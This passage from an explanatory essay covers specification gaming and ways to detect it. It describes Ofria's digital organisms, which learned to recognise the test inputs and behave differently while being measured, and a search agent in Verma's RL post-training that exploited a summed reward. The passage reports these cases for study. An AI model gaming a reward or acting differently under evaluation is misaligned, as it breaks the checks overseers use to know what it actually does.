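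- Time the evaluation, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. An upper limit on elapsed time would also catch the programs that slept.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs, which exposes programs that exploit randomness.
- Test the winners on new data after the experiment.

None of these would reliably have caught Feldt's overflow. The simulator would have returned zero force both times, and new landings would have gone through the same faulty calculation. Detecting that kind of fault requires a test of the evaluator itself, such as the energy-based one.

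The guide also recommends fixed random seeds. These make scores repeatable, but an optimiser can exploit them, so testing winners on new data matters more when the seeds are fixed. The 2018 collection describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that had sped up. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves during the test. When Ofria made the inputs random, the organisms performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so some still passed the test.

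### A disputed laboratory

Sometimes people dispute whether the optimiser's results were good at all. Ma and Zhao open their paper on champion audits with a case from materials science. Researchers used a learned model to rank millions of possible crystals by predicted stability. An autonomous laboratory guided by those rankings then reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. Outside experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known.

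Ma and Zhao summarise the critics' conclusion but not the laboratory's reply, so their account can't settle how many of the compounds were new. It also doesn't show that the search exploited errors in the stability score, which was bounded because the list of crystals was finite. Misidentifying a compound is an error in analysing what the laboratory made, and calling a known compound new is an error in searching the literature, so a perfect stability model would not have prevented either.

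A champion audit that relied on the laboratory's own analysis could have repeated the same mistakes. Ma and Zhao credit the correction to experts who checked the top-ranked results themselves.

### Failures that nobody writes up

Recent reports from language-model training describe a similar gap between the score and the result. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A bounded reward can also climb slowly for thousands of steps, so the long rise doesn't show that the reward was unbounded. Verma also trained a search agent on a reward with five components, and the agent exploited the reward when the components were added together. If each component were worth up to 1 point, an agent could score 4 points without a correct answer. To address this, Verma made the reward depend on correctness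 first. Google Cloud describes the same risk for sums of scores.

Verma worked with one or a few graphics processors and wrote the book partly because published research mostly covers the small fraction of training runs that worked. Collections of anecdotes have the opposite bias and over-represent striking failures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls a mismatch between the score and the goal probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers, but this is a judgement by people who were collecting surprises. A lens 20 metres thick makes a good story, but a designer would probably correct one that was 2 millimetres too thick without telling anyone.

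Neither kind of report counts all the runs, so a hundred anecdotes could reflect one failure in every ten runs or one in every million. Although most of these cases were bounded, bounded faults may not be more common than unbounded ones. Many missing limits make a solver stop with an error message, and a modeller who simply adds the limit and carries on has nothing striking to report.
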